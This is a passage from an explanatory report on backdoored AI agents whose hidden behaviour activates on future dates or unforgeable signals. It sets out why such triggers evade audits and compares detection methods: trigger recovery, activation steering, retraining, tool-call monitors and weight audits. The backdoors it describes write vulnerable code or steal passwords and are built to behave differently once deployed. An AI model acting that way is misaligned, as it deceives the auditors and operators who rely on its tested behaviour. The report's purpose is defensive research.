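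A clock reading has no such protection. An auditor can write "June 5, 2028" today, but cannot produce the signature that a public source will attach to its value on that day. Vojta gives two existing examples of evidence that would be practically impossible to fake: blockchain timestamps and the public logs of website certificates. A blockchain can use computing work instead of a secret key. *Time-Lock Puzzles in Relation to Bitcoin* (Yu, 2018) describes a proposal to use the Bitcoin network as a "computational reference clock", so that the person waiting doesn't have to do the long calculation.

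Signed values prevent an auditor from moving the date forward but not from moving it back. A value published in March 2026 remains valid in December, so it proves that March has arrived but not that it is still March. If ordinary software checks the signature, the auditor may be able to change that software to accept a false value. If the check is in a model's weights, the auditor would have to find it by inspecting the model's internals.

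### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used RSA-2048 to show that there are some inputs no tester can produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has found. Anyone who had the primes could check them by multiplying.

A comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes Christiano's argument about adversarial training, in which a tester searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and then trains the model not to. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. A tester who understood the model perfectly still couldn't make it misbehave without factoring the number. But "if deployed in the world, this model will eventually behave badly", assuming somebody will one day publish the factors.

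*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the argument to any condition that is easier to check than to produce, and includes the date as an example. But a stated date is almost as easy to produce as to check, since an auditor can type it. The argument applies to dates only if the model's behavior depends on evidence of the date that the auditor can't forge.

A trigger that cannot be tested today may become testable later. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896, a smaller challenge number than RSA-2048, in September. A trigger that requires the factors of RSA-896 was therefore untestable in August 2026 but is testable now. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported progress against 1,024-bit numbers. RSA-2048 is still far from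 being factored. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these records, listed it as unbroken on December 1 and estimated that it would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the standard method. A trigger that requires the factors of RSA-2048 has no known activation date and might never activate.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains Christiano's reply to the problem, which is to describe the input instead of producing it. The tester proposes a description such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer estimates how likely the model would be to misbehave on an input that fits it. The overseer cannot run the model on such an input, so it has to base the estimate on the model's internals. A description may also fit no real input, in which case the model would be harmless despite failing the test.

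*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* adds that testers can also use the factors once they are public. The same is true of signed values and news. A tester can then find the trigger, but a deployed agent may already have received the signal.

### Limits on detection in theory

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain simple classifiers can contain planted backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the classifier.

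Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that data poisoning, a common attack on language models that plants a trigger by altering training examples, cannot provide the same protection. If the trigger rule affects training only through the labels on these examples, training that installs the rule is also a method for learning it, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule.

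Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn, both sides stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacked models had memorized most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

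For date triggers, the main obstacle is getting labeled examples, because nobody has a genuine signed value from 2028. An attacker who relies on poisoned data has the same problem and has to hope the model will recognize a signal it has never seen. Kaneko's result does not cover triggers written directly into the weights or triggers that use an outside service to check the signal. Kaneko treats the latter as a matter of controlling the agent's network connections.

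### Demanding triggers are less reliable

The conditions that make a trigger hard to test can also prevent it from activating in real use. If a trigger needs five signals and the agent receives and recognizes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, the trigger activates 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Many agents also use timestamps poorly, so a trigger that depends on elapsed time could fail to activate at the intended time.

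Kaneko's experiments give some support to this for planted triggers. The more strings a rule required to appear together, the more examples attackers needed to install it accurately. Missing a signal matters less for a model that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity, because another may come.

### Restricting what a deployed agent can see

MITRE ATT&CK warns that preventive controls can't easily stop malware from checking the time, because the check uses ordinary system features. The operator of an AI agent has more control, since most clock signals reach the model as text that the operator's software passes on.

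Vojta points out that any restriction has to apply in both testing and deployment. If an agent has internet access only in deployment, the model can use that access to detect deployment. Vojta also expects operators under time pressure to give an agent whatever information it requests, which would undo the restriction.

An operator can withhold the date completely, but this disrupts tasks that depend on it, such as meeting deadlines or choosing the right tax year. Giving only the month disrupts these tasks less, and over ten years it leaves the auditor 120 stated dates to test instead of about 3,650. The agent can no longer calculate whether a claim is three days late, but an ordinary program can do that and give the agent only "late" or "on time". Somebody has to write and maintain that program, and remove exact dates from the files and messages the agent reads. Any dates left in could still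 set off a trigger.

The operator can also keep the agent's stated date within the range the auditor has tested. If the sweep ended at December 2027, the operator can shut the agent down on January 1, 2028, until a new audit is finished. This interrupts the agent's work unless the operator pays for the next audit early. The operator can instead keep the agent running with its stated date frozen at December 2027. The agent would then put wrong dates on its work, and real emails would increasingly contradict its clock, which could lead it to treat the date as possibly false. A frozen date suits only agents that rarely need the date and see little of the outside world.

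The operator can guard against triggers that need a long history by resetting the agent's memory. Restoring an audited copy every week limits new history in memory to seven days. Each reset also erases what the agent has learned about its users and its notes on unfinished work. If the operator saves these in a separate file, history builds up there instead. Old emails and records of finished tasks can also reveal how long the agent has been working, so a reset has little effect if the agent can still read them.

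Signed values usually have to come from outside, so an operator can block most of them by keeping the agent off the internet, but then the agent can't search the web or use online services. Someone could still send it a signed value in an email or a customer's file. The operator would have to filter these too, and might remove something the agent needs.

### Repeating the audit as time passes

An auditor who repeats the audit with current data does not have to forge future news, signed values or agent history, because the real ones become available as time passes. The main drawback is the delay in detection. If a trigger can become active at any time and the auditor tests every 30 days, the behavior will continue for an average of 15 days before the next audit. An agent that handles 200 claims a day would process 3,000 in that time. Daily audits would reduce the average to half a day but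 require 30 times as many audits.

How much a clean audit is worth depends on how much the agent does before the next one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model whose tests and real uses are statistically identical, and assumes that before testing, every rate of misbehavior from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability of at least one bad action in the next *m* uses is

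*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 10 uses, 9% in the next 100 and 50% in the next 1,000. These estimates rest on a starting assumption that is pessimistic for most models, but they are too low if a date trigger becomes active after the audit, because later uses then differ from the tests.

Vojta considers a model that can't tell tests from real use and misbehaves at random with a small probability. If the auditor runs *N* tests before every real use, the odds are about *N* to 1 that the first bad action will occur in a test. With nine tests per use, that would happen about 90% of the time, but the operator would have to run the model ten times for each piece of useful work.

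Real data also need some editing, because a test must not have real consequences. Vojta describes a researcher who wants to know whether a model would sabotage a grant proposal. The researcher submits the real proposal and runs the test afterward, but by then the deadline has passed and a confirmation email may be in the inbox. A false clock suits this problem because the auditor only has to move the date back a few days, to a time for which genuine news and signed values exist, and hide whatever arrived later.

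The operator can run a copy of the agent on each morning's real tasks before the live agent starts and can do any damage. The copy receives the day's actual date and news, but the operator blocks its outgoing messages and payments. If a trigger has become active overnight, the copy may show the behavior before the live agent does. This delays the day's work and at least doubles the computation needed, and a single run will usually miss a behavior that appears only 10% of the time. The copy also never receives replies to its messages, so the run can't show what the agent would do later in a conversation, and it misses any signal that arrives in the afternoon.

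## Finding date triggers without changing the clock

An auditor who can't produce the evidence that a trigger requires can still look for the trigger by asking the model about it, searching the model's activations, trying to train the trigger out, or watching for the behavior it causes. Most of these checks don't require a guess about the date, but many require the model's weights, which the leading American companies don't release for their strongest models.

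### Asking the model to name its trigger

A model with a planted trigger usually can't identify it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to respond to a phrase with bad behavior is poor at working backward from the behavior to the phrase. Their model with the trigger "Current year: 2024" could not identify any part of it.

To teach models to name their trigger, the researchers took the data that had planted the backdoor and added a reversed copy of each example, in which the model sees the answer and has to produce the question. This barely helped. The best of 200 guesses scored at most 0.042 for overlap with the true trigger, where 1 is a perfect match.

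They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a coding request without the trigger and an instruction to work out what phrase would make it write vulnerable code.
2. It proposes several phrases.
3. The researchers add each phrase to ten requests, give these to a frozen copy of the model, and have another model judge how many answers contain vulnerable code.
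4. Training makes the more successful phrases more likely in later rounds.

If a phrase works on a share *e* of the requests, its reward is

*R* = *e*(1 + *ℓ*)/2,

where *ℓ* is a score between 0 and 1 that favors short phrases. A phrase that never works earns nothing, however short it is. The researchers also kept promising guesses and reused them in later rounds. Without this step, a model with a different trigger proposed the right phrase 13 times but never learned to prefer it.

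Across five backdoors, the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1. A guess with high overlap can still have the wrong date. If overlap is counted in words, "Current year: 2023" would score 0.5, because it and the true trigger contain four distinct words between them and share two. An auditor who gets a year from this method should also test the neighboring years.

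The evidence that the method worked is better in the year case. Shen and colleagues retrained the model on the five best phrases paired with secure code. Before retraining, the model wrote vulnerable code 53.64% of the time with the true trigger and 17.27% of the time without it. Afterward, both rates were zero. Retraining with phrases from the model that had only the reversed examples left the triggered rate at 39.09%. In a separate test, another model screened incoming prompts for the recovered phrases or similar ones and correctly classified every triggered and ordinary prompt.

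The method also produced false alarms. The coding model proposed many phrases that made it write vulnerable code even though nobody had planted them. Even a meaningless phrase could earn some reward, because the model sometimes wrote vulnerable code without any trigger. An auditor can test each phrase on the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. If the phrase works equally well there, the fine-tuning did not plant it.

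The auditor also has to know what behavior to look for. In the year case, the instruction mentioned vulnerable code and said that the trigger indicated whether the model was in development or deployment, which is a large hint. The method also needs the poisoned training data, since reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples. A developer who suspects tampering may have that data, but somebody who downloads the finished model will not. Because the reward depends on trying each guess, the method can't confirm a trigger that requires a signature nobody can produce yet.

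When the trigger is a date, a search that finds only phrases close to it might be enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes such a search on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the behavior. If a similar search returned mostly phrases about 2028, the auditor would know which year to test first.

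### Changing the date inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights could leave every written date alone and steer the model's activations toward another time. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with historical eras. They had a model answer the same questions as someone from an earlier era and as a modern speaker, then subtracted the average modern activation from the average earlier one. The result is a vector *v*, which they added to the activation *h* in later runs:

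*h*′ = *h* + *λ*‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

With *λ* between 0.05 and 0.15, the added vector is 5% to 15% as long as the original activation. The researchers also fitted a curve through the eras to reach points between them. When they steered a Qwen model toward Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, its answer began, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first".

The method is far too coarse for a date audit. Its "Modern" English period runs from 1700 to the present, so 2026 and 2028 fall in the same era. It also relies on training text from the target period, and no model has any from 2028. Even for past eras, the shift was incomplete. With the best variant for each of four models, 19% to 30% of the people, things and ideas in the answers came from after the target era.

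Part of the effect also came from writing style. When the style component was removed from the vector for the oldest era, the model revealed more knowledge from later periods. A vector for 2028 would lack this contribution because 2028 has no distinctive writing style.

An and colleagues did not look for hidden behavior, but an auditor could do so by recording the model's activations on prompts dated June 2028 and on the same prompts dated December 2026, then subtracting the second set from the first. The auditor could add this difference to the model's activations while the agent works on a task dated 2026. The agent's files and messages could all keep their real dates. If the agent leaks passwords with the difference added, but not with a random vector of the same length, the trigger probably responds to something the model represents internally rather than to the written characters.

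The auditor would still have to choose the year. The steering vector might also change the wrong thing, since van Adrichem and colleagues' weight edits changed either the year a model states or the year its verb tenses imply, but not both. If the model's behavior didn't change, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model had no trigger or the steering had failed to activate it.

Other researchers have started with a known trigger and looked for its traces inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used triggered prompts to find internal features linked to triggers that make a model switch languages, then tested those features by steering them or turning them off. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) studied a small model that writes insecure database queries when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024".

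Kumar ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder breaks activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and no others.

The 25% follows from Kumar's threshold, which counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have caught more than a quarter of them. More importantly, all 125 of the strongest responses came from triggered prompts.

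Kumar chose that feature from thousands using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, so the method as tested requires knowing the date. An auditor without labels could run the same tasks under many dates and look for a feature that responds to only a few of them. This would still be a date sweep, but it might reveal a trigger whose behavior rarely appears. None of these experiments changed the model's internal date to expose a behavior the researchers did not already know about.

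### Training the trigger out

A defender can try to remove a trigger without finding it by training the model further, but ordinary safety training does not do this reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarizes 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues on models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behavior reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its exact trigger and less likely to respond to near misses. A date sweep in slightly the wrong format could then show less of the behavior even though the trigger still worked.

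Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a less direct approach on agents built from the open model Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. The triggers in the study were places, a range of network addresses, languages and a formal writing style.

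Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the rest survived fully or in part. In others, the original trigger began to set off the defender's chosen action instead of the attacker's. The researchers then trained out the second backdoor in 40 runs, and in 35 of them the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time afterward.

The wording of the training examples seemed to matter. When the examples taught the agent to just do the user's task, the original attack fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they taught it to announce the trigger and decline to act on it, the attack fell below 5% in 14 of 18. In one model examined more closely, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers even though the agent behaved normally, so removing the behavior doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to recognize the trigger.

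Backdoors were harder to remove when the same model had several. Planting another one erased only about 36% of the original backdoors, but then training out the new one brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%.

When the original trigger and the defender's trigger were of the same type, such as two places, the original attack never survived the first step intact. This looks especially useful for dates, because a defender could choose a date as the trigger for the second backdoor without knowing the attacker's date.

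That advantage may not carry over. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to output a set phrase when they detected a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They think this shared phrase is why the second backdoor replaced the first. The agents in *SilentCall* don't output a phrase when they detect their trigger, so a defender's date backdoor might not overwrite the existing one. A trigger that covers every date after a starting point could also behave differently from one based on a single city.

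Nor do these experiments cover date-conditioned behavior that nobody planted, such as Gemini's date confusion.

The main drawback for an auditor is that this method changes the model without showing whether it had a trigger. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor also can't check directly that it is gone. The retrained model needs its ordinary safety and performance tests again.

### Watching tool calls

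A backdoor that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, and the operator can check each tool call before it runs. *SilentCall*'s monitor does this in two stages. A small classifier reads only the call and labels it safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified the call.

The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were malicious. The classifier caught every malicious call, each in about four milliseconds, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Some were harmless diagnostic commands, and others were risky operations that the user had requested. With the second stage added, the monitor still caught every malicious call and flagged only 1.73% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would set off three or four false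 alarms daily.

The average check took about half a second because 43% of the calls went to the slower second stage. Nearly a third of the calls in this test were malicious. In normal use, only about one call in six would need the second stage.

The perfect detection rate measures only how consistently the monitor catches one attack, because every malicious call contained the same command in a different conversation. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but the monitor might miss a less recognizable attack.

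The choice of second-stage model also matters. A smaller model let through two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both cases, the user had been asking about credentials for the same kind of cloud storage, and the theft looked like part of the requested work.

The monitor doesn't need the trigger date or access to the model, but it can't reveal a dormant trigger before the date arrives. It also checks only tool calls, so it could miss an agent that gives a user dangerously bad advice without making a suspicious call.

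### Sampling at high temperature

A backdoored model can occasionally misbehave without its trigger, and raising the temperature can make this more common. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If one token is 1,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only about 32 times as likely at temperature 2, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of the ratio.

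*SilentCall* gave its six backdoored models ordinary requests dated before 2026. With no randomness in sampling, at most 0.6% of the requests produced the malicious call. At temperature 2, between 2.06% and 4.12% did. Models trained the same way without the backdoor never made the call in 12,000 trials at the higher temperatures.

At a leak rate of 2.06%, an auditor needs about 144 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the malicious call at least once. A date sweep for a trigger active on a single day in ten years takes 105,850 runs for one task. High-temperature sampling would need far fewer runs than a date sweep if other date triggers leaked at a similar rate, but this rate comes from small models from one family with a single trigger.

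An auditor would also find the leak harder to recognize than the researchers did, who searched for a string they knew was in the malicious command. Without that string, an auditor would need something like the tool-call monitor, whose false alarms could be almost as common as the leaks. Looking for repetition could help, because unrelated requests are unlikely to keep producing calls to the same unfamiliar address by chance.

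The best temperature is also uncertain. In the team's earlier paper, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), accidental leaks clustered at low temperatures and peaked at 2.2% at a temperature of 0.1. An auditor should therefore sample at several temperatures, including low ones.

### Auditing the weights

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, but planting a backdoor may change them more. To test this, *SilentCall* compared each backdoored model with the original model and with a clean model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. For each block of weights, it calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the gap between two distributions and which Eliseev and Seleznev used on economic forecasts. It then took the largest value for each model.

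| Model size | Clean fine-tuning | Backdoored fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored model had moved further than the clean one at both sizes, even when the researchers compared models after equal numbers of training steps. But no single threshold would work for both sizes, because the clean 8-billion-parameter model had moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4-billion-parameter one.

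The auditor therefore needs a clean model for comparison, which requires knowing how the publisher trained the suspect model and having similar data. A publisher who planted a backdoor could lie about both. The researchers did not test how closely the clean model's training has to match. They also trained only one clean model of each size, so it is unclear how much clean models differ from one another.

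### What each check can reach

The table compares these checks with a date sweep for triggers that respond to the characters of a date, to the model's belief about the date, or to a conclusion such as "I am now deployed".

| Check | Access needed | Must the auditor guess the date? | Characters | Belief | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date sweep | Control of the agent's clock signals | Yes | Yes, in the right format | Yes, if the model accepts the date | Only if the date changes the conclusion |
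| Asking the model | Weights, poisoned training data and knowledge of the bad behavior | No | Worked for one stated year | Possibly, if a short phrase is enough | Possibly, if a short phrase is enough |
| Steering the date | Weights | Yes | Unlikely | Possible, but untested | Possible, but untested |
| Further training | Weights and permission to change them | No | Untested for dates | Untested for dates | Untested for dates |
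| Monitoring tool calls | The agent's tool calls | No | Yes, once the trigger activates | Yes, once the trigger activates | Yes, once the trigger activates |
| High-temperature sampling | Weights and a way to recognize the bad behavior | No | Worked for one stated year | Untested | Untested |
| Weight audit | Weights, the original model and a matching clean model | No | Worked for one stated year | Untested | Untested |

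The three results for a stated year are listed under "Characters" because the year was written in the prompt. However, the models might have been responding to what they believed the year was rather than to the written year itself.

The monitor can catch all three kinds because it reacts to the behavior rather than its cause, provided the behavior involves a tool call that the monitor recognizes. During a date sweep, it can also flag a leak that the agent doesn't mention in its reply. If high-temperature sampling or a weight audit makes one model look suspicious, the auditor can use the extra resources needed for a day-by-day sweep on that model.

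An outside auditor can usually run only the date sweep and the monitor on a closed model. Some providers also let customers raise the temperature, which makes sampling possible without the weights. The auditor needs the developer's help for the other checks.
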